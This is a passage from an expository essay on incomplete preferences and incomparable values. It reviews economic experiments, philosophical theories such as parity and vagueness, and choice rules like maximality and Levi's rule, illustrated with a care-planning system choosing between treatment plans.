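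X ≽ Y if and only if the expected value of *u* is at least as high under X as under Y for every distribution in Π.

Bewley added a rule for choosing when the distributions disagree: the agent keeps the status quo, and leaves it only if every distribution in Π favours the change. (This is one of several possible rules for choosing across a gap.)

Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, and a woman thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. For simplicity, let her utility equal the money she gains. If the ticket costs $5, her expected gain from buying it is 10 × 0.4 − 5 = −$1 at the lowest probability and 10 × 0.6 − 5 = $1 at the highest. She doesn't buy, because her expected gain isn't positive at every probability in the range. At $3.50, her expected gain is between $0.50 and $2.50, so she buys.

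If she already owns a ticket and someone offers her $5 for it, selling also has an expected gain between −$1 and $1, so she keeps it. She buys at prices below $4, sells at prices above $6 and does nothing in between. A person who was sure the chance of rain was 0.5 would buy below $5 and sell above it.

An agent can consider several probabilities and still have complete preferences. In the maxmin expected utility model, an agent values each option at its lowest expected utility across those probabilities. The ticket is then worth $4, so the agent prefers $4.50 in cash. Its preferences are complete because it gives each option a single value. Bewley's agent has no preference between the ticket and $4.50, because it prefers one option to another only if that option is better under every probability.

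*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs, which Bewley's model captures, from indecisiveness in tastes, which it models with one probability distribution and a set of utility functions. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of someone who can't choose between two insurance policies. She may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill, or unsure how much risk she is willing to bear. Information about her health could help in the first case but not in the second.

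The gap between plans A and B is a matter of tastes in this sense, since the system knows both plans' scores exactly. A clinical trial might narrow a doctor's estimate of how well plan A works, but it couldn't supply the exchange rate between health and autonomy. (Ethicists disagree about why such a rate might be missing, and some appeal to parity or vagueness.)

Both kinds of indecision can occur together. Nielsen and Rigotti describe a model by Galaabaatar and Karni in which an agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every combination of a probability distribution and a utility function in a given set. Nau shows that this set may not be convex. Each combination evaluates outcomes by multiplying a probability by a utility, and the average of two such products isn't generally another product of the same kind.

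### Attempts to measure incompleteness

Danan and Ziegelmeyer let people postpone choices between lotteries and sure amounts of money to a later session. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, report that people did so even when it cost them a little. Someone who is merely indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay, but others might pay to keep their options open in case their tastes change, for example. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that they may want more time to learn what they prefer.

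Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, which involves no delay, gave participants 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Participants won €15 if a ball drawn from the selected urn was their chosen colour. The first urn's mix was known and changed by five balls at a time, from all red to all black. The second urn's mix was unknown and stayed the same. Participants could also say they were indifferent and let a fair random device choose. About half chose this option repeatedly, which no single probability for the unknown urn would explain.

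Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, hardly anyone chose the indifference option more than once. However, some people with complete preferences like to randomise when they don't know the odds. For example, flipping a coin to decide whether to bet on rain or against it gives them exactly a one-half chance of winning, however likely rain is. Halevy and colleagues note that sufficiently general models of this attitude could explain the repeated choices. Cettolin and Riedl therefore also tested, in their 2019 version, whether people would pay to keep the randomisation.

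Nielsen and Rigotti tried to measure gaps in people's preferences more directly, in an online experiment with over 1,300 participants. Participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, such as one that paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. They could rank the gambles, say they were indifferent, or say they didn't know. The researchers used the rankings to estimate each participant's preferences, predicted what she would choose in a question she never saw, and paid her according to that predicted choice, which gave her a reason not to guess.

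In the main sample, 39% of participants said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, but they said this in only about 3% of comparisons. The share of participants who said it at least once rose to 76% when the researchers made the gambles more complex and ambiguous. Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme doesn't guarantee truthful answers, and that participants who wanted to randomise had no way to make the estimate produce a random choice.

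The two experiments suggest different sources of incompleteness. Cettolin and Riedl found repeated use of the indifference option almost only when the odds were unknown, which suggests that incompleteness comes from beliefs. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 43% of people who were unsure of their beliefs and 36% of those who were sure reported gaps in their preferences. Telling participants the exact odds barely changed the share who did, which suggests that incompleteness comes from tastes. The difference may be partly due to how the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rigotti counted anyone who reported a single gap, and these people reported gaps in only about 7% of comparisons. Cettolin and Riedl looked for repeated use of the indifference option in 21 choices, so they could easily have missed such rare gaps.

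Halevy and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the reasons for randomising. In each of 12 rounds, 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could randomise between the bets. For each bet, they also stated what known chance of winning the same prize they would consider equally good, and could give a range instead of a single number. Everyone prefers more money, so any gaps in their preferences had to come from their beliefs.

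Participants randomised in 63% of rounds. In 32% of those rounds, they valued both bets at exactly 0.5, which fits indifference. In another 38%, their answers fitted complete preferences with a liking for mixtures. Neither kind of model could explain the remaining 30%, which Halevy and colleagues attribute to incomplete preferences. Excluding the check rounds and anyone who failed one of the three easy checks lowers this to 26%. Halevy and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound, since a person with incomplete preferences can still give answers that fit complete ones. But they reach it by eliminating other explanations, so it depends on whether they considered the right ones.

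One comparison in the experiment is especially relevant to choices between several objectives. Participants found a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles about equally hard to judge, choosing the larger shape 58% and 55% of the time. For the squares, which differ only in side length, half of the participants valued both bets at exactly 0.5. For the rectangles, which differ in height and width, only 18% did, and 54% gave at least one range. Participants seem to have been undecided when they had to combine two dimensions, but closer to indifferent when they had to judge only one.

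The answers also fitted Bewley's model fairly well. If someone thinks the left shape's chance of being larger is between 0.5 and 0.7, the right shape's chance is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the four end points average 0.5. In 51% of the rounds where participants gave a range, the average was between 0.49 and 0.51. Standard complete models with several probabilities imply that the two upper end points add up to at most 1, but their sum averaged 1.26. Halevy and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to test Bewley's model. Anyone who gave 0.4 to 0.6 for both shapes out of habit would also have produced an average of 0.5.

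### What happens when people have to choose

When Nielsen and Rigotti gave participants the same comparisons without the options "indifferent" and "don't know", violations of transitivity became far more common. About a third of these violations were attributable to indifference or gaps in their preferences that participants had reported when they had those options. Forced choices can therefore mislead people who infer preferences from them, including developers who train AI systems on such choices.

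95% of participants stated a strict preference when they were free not to, then chose the opposite when forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as signs of gaps in preferences that people hadn't reported, but they accept that some may be errors. Reversals were most common on the questions that other people most often declined to answer, which supports their interpretation. But difficult questions would also produce more errors, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

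*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that people who could defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. Some people's deferrals kept them from fitting the standard model. Most of them were better described by a model with transitive but incomplete preferences, in which a person chooses when one option is best and defers otherwise.

Experiments that let people choose several options give less support to incompleteness. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, offered 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them select as many items as they liked from each. The choices of 72% were close to maximising a single utility function, and 83% of these people were indifferent between at least two items. Bouacida also allowed multiple selections and found that complete, transitive preferences explained 40% of people's choices. Allowing for incomplete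 preferences explained no more, while letting preferences depend on the menu raised the figure to 96%. Inconsistent choices alone are therefore weak evidence of incomplete preferences, because the menu may change what people want.

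## How ethicists explain incomparable options

Experiments can show that a person doesn't rank two options, but not whether one option is better. A patient with no preference between plans A and B may have overlooked something that makes one of them better. Ethicists ask whether one option is better than the other and, if not, whether the two are equally good.

One option can be better than another in one respect and worse in a different one, so a comparison has to specify a respect, which the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the "covering consideration". One treatment plan may be better than another for a patient's health, but it is harder to say which is better for the patient overall. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) discusses a well-known example from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of Sartre's students could either stay in France to look after his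 mother or leave for England to join the Free French. Neither option seems better than the other, and they don't seem equally good.

### The small-improvement argument

The most influential argument that such cases exist is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz applied to value in the 1980s. Chang's version compares a particular career as a clarinettist with a particular career as a lawyer. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, set out its three premises:

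1. *Neither career is better than the other.* Each is better in some ways, and there is no obvious way to weigh these against each other.
2. *The musical career with an extra $10 in salary is better than the same career without it.* Nothing else about the career has changed.
3. *The improved musical career is not better than the legal career.* It would be strange if $10 settled such a difficult comparison.

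This argument applies the sweetening test to value instead of preference. If the original careers were equally good, the improved musical career would be better than the legal one, but it is not (premise 3). Neither original career is better than the other (premise 1), so none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between the original careers.

Dorr and colleagues credit the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who used it in 1974 against the completeness axiom itself.

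Premise 2 is hard to deny. The other two are more doubtful, because one career may be better even if we can't say which. Ethicists disagree about whether these premises are true and what follows if they are.

| Explanation | Premises 1 and 3 | How the careers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Both true | They don't |
| Parity | Both true | They are on a par, a fourth relation |
| Vagueness | Not both true, but it is indefinite which is false | One is better or they are equal, but it is indefinite which |
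| Ignorance | Not both true, but we don't know which is false | One is better or they are equal, but we don't know which |

Dorr and colleagues suspect that the argument proves too much. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. She doesn't seem committed to saying that one more term of teaching would have made one CV better than the other. They suggest that we often use "equally good" loosely and switch to a stricter standard when someone mentions a small difference. If so, there may be no single standard on which all three premises are true. This seems right about the CVs but less convincing about the careers, because even a raise of several thousand dollars, which matters by any ordinary standard, might not settle the comparison.

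### Options that can't be compared

Raz accepted the argument and concluded that the careers are incomparable. The best reason to agree with him is that nothing seems to determine how much each consideration should count. If the legal career were better, that would depend on how security is weighed against creativity, and there seems to be no reason to favour one way of weighing them over another.

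The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar point about probability in 1921. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. One set had more experiments, another varied the conditions more carefully, and the third supported a generalisation with wider scope. Keynes thought the question of which generalisation was most probable had no answer.

Raz also argued that some relationships depend on a refusal to make comparisons. On his view, someone who asks how much money time with her spouse is worth has misunderstood marriage, because believing that the relationship can't be exchanged for money is part of having it. But this belief doesn't show that time with a spouse and money are incomparable. A person might refuse every offer because she thinks time with her spouse is far better than money.

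The main objection to incomparability is that very different things can often be compared. For example, a brilliant poet is a better artist than a terrible novelist. If difference in kind prevented comparison, this judgement would make no sense. A defender of incomparability can reply that differences in kind prevent comparison only when neither option is much better than the other. Chang's argument for parity is meant to show that this reply fails.

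### Parity

In Chang (2002), *The possibility of parity*, the conclusion is that two items can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her "chaining argument" begins with two artists who pass the small-improvement test, such as a good poet and a good novelist:

- Imagine a series of novelists, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. The last is terrible.
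- The terrible novelist is clearly worse than the poet, so these two are comparable.
- A small change in one respect can't make two very different items incomparable if they were comparable before.
- We can therefore work back along the series, and each novelist, including the original one, is comparable with the poet.

The small-improvement argument rules out that either option is better or that the two are equally good, so some other relation must hold between them. According to Chang, the difference between two items on a par has a size but favours neither.

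The third step is the weak one. Suppose the care-planning system compares plan B at (2,8) with versions of plan A whose health score falls from 8 to 2, taking them from (8,2) to (2,2). The system can compare B with the plan at (2,2), because B dominates it, but has a gap between B and a plan at (3,2), or even (2.01,2). An arbitrarily small change in one respect can therefore create a gap where there was none.

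Chang could reply that this shows only that dominance is a poor guide to value, since almost everyone would think plan B, at (2,8), better for the patient than a plan at (2.01,2). However, less cautious rules have boundaries too. Suppose the weight on health can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. B is then at least as good as a plan at (4,2) at every weight, and the two tie at 3.5 when the weight is 0.75. If we raise the other plan's health score even slightly, it beats B at 0.75 but still loses at lower weights, so neither plan is at least as good as the other at every weight.

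Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares the chaining argument to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but if we accept this at every step, we have to call a single grain a heap. Elson argues that "is comparable with" is vague in the same way, so each step of Chang's argument can seem acceptable even though the conclusion doesn't follow. Chang had anticipated this problem and argued that the term isn't vague. Elson replies that her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

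There may be other reasons to believe in parity. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that it plays a role in practical reasoning that neither the usual three relations (better, worse and equally good) nor incomparability can play. She also proves that intervals of value can't represent parity.

### Vagueness in "better than"

John Broome thinks we don't need a fourth relation, because "better than" is vague. "Tall" is vague because we could draw the line at 180 cm, 181 cm or some other heights without misusing the word. Philosophers call each of these precise meanings a *sharpening*. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and someone is a borderline case if he is tall on some sharpenings but not others.

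For the care plans, we can treat each weight on health from 0.25 to 0.75 as a sharpening of "better for the patient". A is better than B when health has more weight than autonomy, and worse when it has less. At equal weights, A and B are equally good, so A+ is better than B. Every sharpening therefore makes at least one premise of the small-improvement argument false, but no premise is false on every sharpening, which is why each seems acceptable by itself.

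Dorr and colleagues, who favour this explanation, note how cautiously its opponents state their examples. Derek Parfit wrote that there are "no precise truths" about some comparisons, and Amartya Sen wrote that we may be unable to decide. People talk about other borderline cases in the same way. We might say that a man isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either, meaning only that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald.

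Many philosophers think both that "better than" is vague and that some options are incomparable. In his original 1997 argument, Broome tries to show that these two claims conflict. He relies on the *collapsing principle*: if Y is definitely not better than X, and X is not definitely not better than Y, then X is definitely better than Y. The idea is that the case for X being better is stronger than the case for Y being better, and this is enough to make X better.

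Suppose we hold the legal career fixed and raise the clarinettist's salary. At low salaries the legal career is definitely better, and at high salaries the musical career is. If the careers are definitely incomparable at salaries in between, and "better than" is vague, there are also borderline salaries just above this range. At one of these, perhaps $90,000, the legal career is definitely not better, but it is unclear whether the musical career is. The collapsing principle implies that the musical career is then definitely better, which contradicts the assumption that $90,000 is a borderline case. So if "better than" is vague, there can't be a range of salaries at which the careers are definitely incomparable.

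Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. In Elson's counterexample, a traveller prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't care how large they are. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues for the vagueness view without using the principle.

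Broome's new argument uses a version of Sartre's example. On Monday the student can stay with his mother or leave by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By Tuesday the safe route has closed, so he can only stay or leave by a more dangerous one, and he leaves. He ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one. If staying is definitely incomparable with both journeys, each choice was permissible, and it is hard to say what he did wrong.

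Defenders of the vagueness view can reply that every sharpening ranks the safe journey above the dangerous one, so on every sharpening either the safe journey is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous journey. It is therefore definitely true that one of the student's choices was wrong, although there is normally no answer as to which. This is an advantage only if he did something wrong. He may simply have changed his mind on Tuesday, and someone who thinks he was free to do so won't be persuaded.

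Chang objects that borderline cases feel different from hard choices. If a man is borderline bald, we can decide arbitrarily whether to call him bald. But people who disagree about which of the two careers is better seem to have a real disagreement, which an arbitrary decision wouldn't resolve. Dorr and colleagues reply that "good career" is obviously vague, since nobody can say exactly how low a salary would have to be before an otherwise good career stopped being good. Yet they say disagreements about where to draw this line seem just as real.

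### Ignorance of a complete ranking

Perhaps one career is better than the other, or they are exactly equal, and we don't know which. Donald Regan defended complete comparability for one sense of "good" by appealing to the requirements of practical reason.

Ignorance easily explains the small-improvement argument. If you lift two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier, you still can't tell after someone adds a coin to one of them. It would be a mistake to conclude that neither suitcase was heavier and that they didn't weigh the same. Premises 1 and 3 may involve the same mistake, going from "we can't tell that this career is better" to "it isn't better".

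Andersson and Herlitz object that more knowledge doesn't seem to help in the hardest cases. We can weigh the suitcases, but no expert can tell Sartre's student whether his duty to his country outweighs his duty to his mother. With plans A and B, the only thing we might still not know is the correct exchange rate between health and autonomy, and it is hard to see what would make one rate correct.

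Someone who believes in a complete ranking can reply that a fact can exist even if nobody can discover it. Dorr and colleagues, who defend comparability more generally, argue that a single correct way to weigh different considerations is no harder to believe in than a precise cutoff at which one more cent of pay makes a career good. Most philosophers who accept standard logic have to believe in such a cutoff, because standard logic implies that every career is either good or not good. But this comparison will reassure only people who can already accept the cutoff.

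### The argument that everything is comparable

Dorr and colleagues argue that comparability is part of the logic of words like "better", "healthier" and "funnier". Their principle is roughly that if two things can each be assessed for how good they are, one is at least as good as the other. They support it with inferences that seem valid, such as the one from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's". If the papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false.

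Another argument uses a principle called Strong Monotonicity: if X is good and Y isn't, then X is better than Y. Suppose a career as a clarinettist is good at a salary of $50,010 but not at $50,000. If small improvements rarely settle comparisons between very different careers, we should expect some legal career to be incomparable with both. There are two possibilities:

- If the legal career is good, it is better than the musical career at $50,000.
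- If the legal career isn't good, the musical career at $50,010 is better than it.

Either way, the legal career is comparable with one of the musical careers after all. The same reasoning applies at every such line, including the one between good and very good careers. An opponent could insist that incomparability never crosses these lines, but then a small improvement would settle the comparison at each one, which conflicts with the reasoning that made premise 3 plausible.

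The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity, and Risberg and Carlsson (2024) defend incomparability against the arguments based on it. To see what rejecting it could involve, suppose the clinic calls a care plan good if its scores add up to at least 10, but calls one plan better than another only if the first dominates the second. Plan A is good and plan C isn't, yet A isn't better than C. These uses of "good" and "better" are consistent, and anything that dominates a good plan is also good. Still, a patient would be puzzled to hear that the good plan is no better than the other. She could fairly say that the clinic chose an exchange rate when it added the scores.

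The argument is about the ordinary meanings of comparative words, so people can still define a relation with gaps. Logicians sometimes call one proposition "at least as strong as" another when the first entails the second, and in many pairs neither proposition entails the other. Dorr and colleagues don't count such stipulated uses as counterexamples. The care-planning system's ranking is also stipulated, so the argument doesn't show that the ranking is complete. It implies only that the ranking leaves out some facts about which plan is better. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl work out what comparability would imply for preference, credence and choice. They admit that some readers will treat these implications as further reasons to reject comparability.

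### Permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains value in terms of the preferences it is fitting to have. One option is better than another if we are required to prefer it. Two options are equally good if we are required to be indifferent between them. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. If two careers are on a par, two people can choose differently without either being mistaken.

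A person can have one of four attitudes to a pair of options: preferring the first, preferring the second, being indifferent, or having a gap, which means none of the other three. Each attitude is either permissible or impermissible, and at least one must be permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between two options. The four relations in which both preferences are permissible are the forms of parity. If a gap is the only permissible attitude, the options are incomparable in a stricter sense.

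We can represent the model as a set of permissible rankings. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher. Suppose the permissible rankings of the care plans are those given by weights on health from 0.25 to 0.75. Then A+ and B+, which this range left unranked, are on a par, and both are better than C.

Economists' multi-utility representation and the vagueness view also have this structure. In each, a comparison holds only if it holds for every member of a set.

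| Theory | Members of the set | Meaning of disagreement within the set |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-utility representation | Utility functions | The agent has a preferential gap |
| Vagueness | Sharpenings of "better than" | It is indefinite which option is better |
| Rabinowicz's model | Permissible preference rankings | The options are on a par |

Utility functions measure how far apart outcomes are, which lets them rank lotteries, while a ranking may record only the order of outcomes. Rabinowicz's permissible rankings can also leave some pairs of options unranked, but a single utility function always gives a complete ranking. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* combines two of the approaches by adding vagueness to a model of this kind.

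Designers who give a system a range of weights because they are unsure which is correct should try to narrow the range. But if the range represents the different priorities that patients can reasonably have, narrowing it would impose the designers' own priorities on some patients.

Dorr and colleagues object to one of the 15 relations. Suppose the only permissible attitudes are preferring X to Y and being indifferent between them. On Rabinowicz's account, X is at least as good as Y, and Y isn't at least as good as X. This is normally what "better" means, but his account implies that X isn't better, because we aren't required to prefer it. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result, but it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the usual definition is correct.

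Every permissible ranking places the safe journey above the dangerous one, so none can place staying above the safe journey and the dangerous journey above staying. But Broome objects that Sartre's student could have one permissible ranking on Monday and another on Tuesday. To explain what the student did wrong, Rabinowicz would also need a rule against switching between permissible rankings.

### Where economists and ethicists differ

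Economists who discuss incompleteness are concerned with an agent's preferences, while ethicists who accept incomparability hold that the relation "better than" is incomplete. Either can be incomplete without the other. If A+ and B+ are on a par, a patient can still prefer A+. If B+ is better for her, she might still have a preferential gap between the two because she doesn't know that B+ is better. Evidence that people have preferential gaps is therefore not evidence that values are incomparable.

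The two groups also look for different evidence. Economists study what people choose, what they decline to rank and what they will pay to avoid choosing. Ethicists rely on judgements about examples, on the logic of "better", and on whether incomparability helps to solve other problems. One such problem is Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Arguments for this conclusion use a long series of populations, each supposedly better than the last, and they fail if some neighbouring populations are incomparable. Solving the problem this way is weaker evidence for incomparability than a direct judgement about two options, because the argument could have gone wrong somewhere else.

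Whether more information or reflection could close a gap depends on its source. If a gap in someone's preferences comes from uncertain beliefs, evidence can close it. If it comes from unsettled tastes, she may form a preference by thinking about what she wants. If the gap comes from ignorance of which option is better, there is an answer, although it may be impossible to discover. If "better than" is vague, investigation won't help, though we could decide to give the term a more precise meaning. If the options are on a par or incomparable, a person can know everything about them and still find neither better. Chang thinks people can then commit themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it.

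Finally, ethicists disagree about what rationality requires of a person choosing between such options. Many economists require only that she choose a maximal option. Rabinowicz is similarly permissive about a single choice between options on a par. Chang doubts that maximality is enough to make a choice rational. On the ignorance view, a person may choose the worse option without being at fault, but she has a reason to find out more if she can. On Broome's view, it may be that neither choice is definitely permissible.

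Andersson and Herlitz describe medical cases in which two treatments may be incomparable with respect to health because one adds more years to a patient's life and the other improves her quality of life. The clinician's duty to promote health then doesn't settle which treatment to give, so letting the patient decide doesn't conflict with that duty.

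## Rules for choosing when no option is best

An option is *best* if it is at least as good as every other available option, and *maximal* if no available option is better, so every best option is maximal. A clinic has to choose between plans A, B and C, all of which are maximal and none of which is best. Sen (2016), who calls best options "optimal", argues in *Reason and Justice* that choosing a maximal option is enough for a reasoned choice.

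Bradley proves in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that if preferences are transitive and a menu contains a best option, its maximal options are exactly its best ones, so an agent that picks a maximal option will pick a best one. He also proves that every finite menu has a maximal option, as long as strict preferences don't form a cycle.

### Unfinished and final comparisons

In Sen's main example, a man called Ashraf can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf may conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Sen calls this *assertive* incompleteness, since the lack of a ranking is Ashraf's conclusion. Incompleteness is *tentative* if more information or more thought might still produce a ranking.

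Sen regards the advice to find out more in a tentative case as an evasion when the decision is due now. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, had already pointed out that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better. One probably was better, so the incompleteness was tentative, but eating from either would have been better than starving. In the clinic example, sending the patient home without a plan might score (1,1), which all three plans dominate.

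### How acceptable options change with the menu

Maximality often leaves several candidates, and theorists have proposed stricter rules. One way to compare the rules is to see how the options they accept change when the menu does. Bradley discusses three conditions:

- *Contraction.* An option that is acceptable on a menu stays acceptable when the menu loses other options. A diner breaks this condition if he picks chicken over fish and steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the fish has run out.
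- *Union.* An option that is acceptable on each of two menus is also acceptable on the combined menu.
- *All-or-nothing.* If two options are both acceptable, adding more options makes both of them unacceptable or neither.

The table shows the results of applying five rules to the care plans when the weight on health can be anything from 0 to 1. The results for B and C mirror those for A and C.

| Rule | Accepts plans that | A and C | A and B | A, B and C |
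|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | no other plan dominates | A or C | A or B | A, B or C |
| Levi's rule | score highest at some weight | A or C | A or B | A or B |
| Worst-score rule | have the highest lower score | C | A or B | C |
| Levi's rule, then worst score | have the highest lower score among those Levi's rule accepts | C | A or B | A or B |
| Least regret | fall least far behind the top plan at their least favourable weight | A | A or B | C |

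Maximality satisfies contraction and union. It violates all-or-nothing, as when adding A+ to the menu of A and B ruled out only A. Bradley doesn't count this as a flaw, since the condition makes sense only for an agent that judges everything on a single scale. He compares maximality to a vegetarian's rule of rejecting every dish that contains meat. The remaining dishes all pass the test, but they needn't be equally good.

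To apply maximality, a machine only has to compare options in pairs. But the test is very easy to pass. A plan that scores (8.01, 0) on health and autonomy is maximal alongside plan A at (8, 2), because it is 0.01 better on health, although hardly anyone would give up all of a patient's autonomy for that gain.

### Levi's rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an agent choose only from options that are best under at least one of the functions it considers admissible. Discussions of the rule usually concern sets of probabilities, but *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* also applies it to sets of utilities. In the care-planning example, each weight *w* on health gives one utility function:

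- A scores 8*w* + 2(1−*w*) = 2 + 6*w*
- B scores 2*w* + 8(1−*w*) = 8 − 6*w*
- C scores 4*w* + 4(1−*w*) = 4

A beats C when *w* is above 1/3, and B beats C when *w* is below 2/3. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so C is never best and Levi's rule excludes it. The rule can allow other compromises, such as a plan at (6,6), which would be best at every weight between 1/3 and 2/3.

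Levi's rule requires more of an agent than maximality does, because the agent must know which weights are admissible and consider the whole menu at once. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes a method that first finds the maximal options, then solves a linear program for each to check whether any admissible weight makes it best. For C, the program would have no solution, because the weight would have to be both at most 1/3 and at least 2/3.

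The rule breaks union. C is acceptable on a menu with A, since it is best at low weights, and on a menu with B, since it is best at high weights, but it is unacceptable on a menu with both. Bradley gives an example with the same structure, using bets on a coin of unknown bias, and treats it as a reason to prefer maximality. However, C's rejection has a good explanation, because B beats both A and C at the weights where C beats A, so the reason for accepting C disappears once B is available. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues more generally that an agent seeking robust choices can legitimately break standard consistency conditions, because robustness depends on the menu.

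Levi's rule doesn't exclude the plan at (8.01,0), because that plan is still best when the weight on health is above about 0.995. Narrowing the admissible weights to between 0.25 and 0.75 excludes it. C is still maximal in this range because it beats A at 0.25 and B at 0.75, so the two rules still disagree about it.

### The worst-score rule

Another approach is to choose the plan whose lower score is highest. The lower score is 2 for both A and B and 4 for C, so this rule selects C, the only plan Levi's rule excludes. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) explains the version of this rule for probabilities as a game against nature, in which nature picks the worst distribution for the agent. Here, the opponent would see the chosen plan and then pick the weight that makes it look worst. Patients don't normally face such an opponent, but the rule also makes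 sense if a very low score on either objective would be intolerable.

The agent needs scores that it can compare across objectives. If the clinic measured autonomy out of 100 instead of 10, the plans would score (8,20), (2,80) and (4,40), and the rule would select A even though the plans themselves had not changed. Levi's rule gives the same answer on both scales if every weight is admissible, because the change of scale only relabels the weights.

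The worst-score rule gives each plan a single number, so it satisfies all three conditions on menus, but it violates independence. It ranks C above A. But if we mix each equally with B, the mixture with A scores (5,5) and the mixture with C scores (3,6), so the rule ranks the mixture with A higher. Bradley points out that agents who violate independence will pay to avoid free information when they make a series of choices, which is a serious drawback in a machine that acts repeatedly. The rule can also accept a dominated plan, since (4,4) and (4,9) have the same worst score. Removing dominated plans first prevents this, but the rule still violates independence.

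### What the coin flip shows

The even lottery between A and B scores (5,5) and beats C at every weight. A clinic that applies the worst-score rule to only the three listed plans will choose C, even though the system strictly prefers tossing a coin between A and B. If the coin toss is included as an option, the rule selects it, because its worst score is 5 and C's is lower.

Levi's rule never faces this problem. Evren shows, for preferences that meet his open condition on continuity, that an option is best under some admissible utility exactly when it would still be maximal if the agent could also choose any lottery over the menu. The care-planning system breaks the open condition, but the result still holds for it when the menu is finite and both weights are positive. Levi's rule therefore treats every menu as if it already included the lotteries. (The result does need some such restrictions.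 Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if the set of probabilities doesn't contain its own boundary, pairwise comparisons can fail to identify the options that are best under some member, even on menus that include every mixture.)

Evren illustrates the idea with an academic called Klaus, who has to book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether his guest prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another specialises in vegetarian food, and a third offers both at a lower quality. No restaurant is better than another for both kinds of guest, so all three are maximal. But if the third restaurant is less than half as good as the right specialist, and the wrong specialist is worth nothing, choosing between the specialists at random is better on average for either kind of guest than booking the third.

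The argument is more convincing for Klaus than for the clinic. His guest has only one taste, and a coin toss gives an even chance of satisfying it. The patient cares about both health and autonomy, and whichever way the coin lands she will get a plan that scores 2 on one of them. (Whether an agent can reasonably prefer a lottery to C when it prefers neither of the lottery's outcomes is a dispute about risk.)

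Someone who prefers C for this reason should question the set of utility functions. Every function considered is a weighted sum, so a drop from 4 to 2 on one objective lowers the total by the same amount as a drop from 8 to 6. Multiplying the scores instead gives all three plans 16, and a function that penalised low scores still more heavily would rank C first. If the designers included such a function, Levi's rule would accept C. How well the rule works therefore depends on the set of functions, and designers who list only weighted sums have already excluded plans like C.

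### Combining the rules

Levi suggested using the worst-case rule to break ties among the options his rule accepts. This combination violates contraction. On a menu of A and C, Levi's rule accepts both and the tie-break selects C. When B is added, Levi's rule excludes C, so the combined rule allows A. Removing B makes A unacceptable again.

Bradley also proposes a rule based on regret. On a menu of A and C, A falls at most 2 points behind C (when all the weight is on autonomy) and C falls at most 4 behind A (when it is all on health), so the rule selects A. When B is added, A can fall 6 points behind B, while C is still never more than 4 behind the top plan, so the rule selects C. The rule breaks both contraction and union, but it excludes plans like the one at (8.01,0) when A is available.

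Under both rules, adding B changes which of A and C is acceptable. This matters for a machine that receives its menus from other people. A supplier who wanted the clinic to buy C instead of A could add B to the menu so that a system that minimises regret would switch to C, even though the system won't choose B. Adding B doesn't change how maximality or the worst-score rule treats A and C, because B dominates neither of them and doesn't change their scores.

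### Settling a choice between A and B

None of the five rules can choose between A and B, whose scores are mirror images. The agent needs some further way to decide.

**Keeping the status quo.** If the patient is already on plan A, the system can leave her on it unless another plan is strictly better, as in Bewley's model. The system needs only a record of her current plan. Two patients with the same menu may end up on different plans, so an observer who doesn't know their starting points could see violations of contraction. With the starting point fixed, the rule satisfies contraction and union, but it can violate all-or-nothing when several plans are strictly better than the current one.

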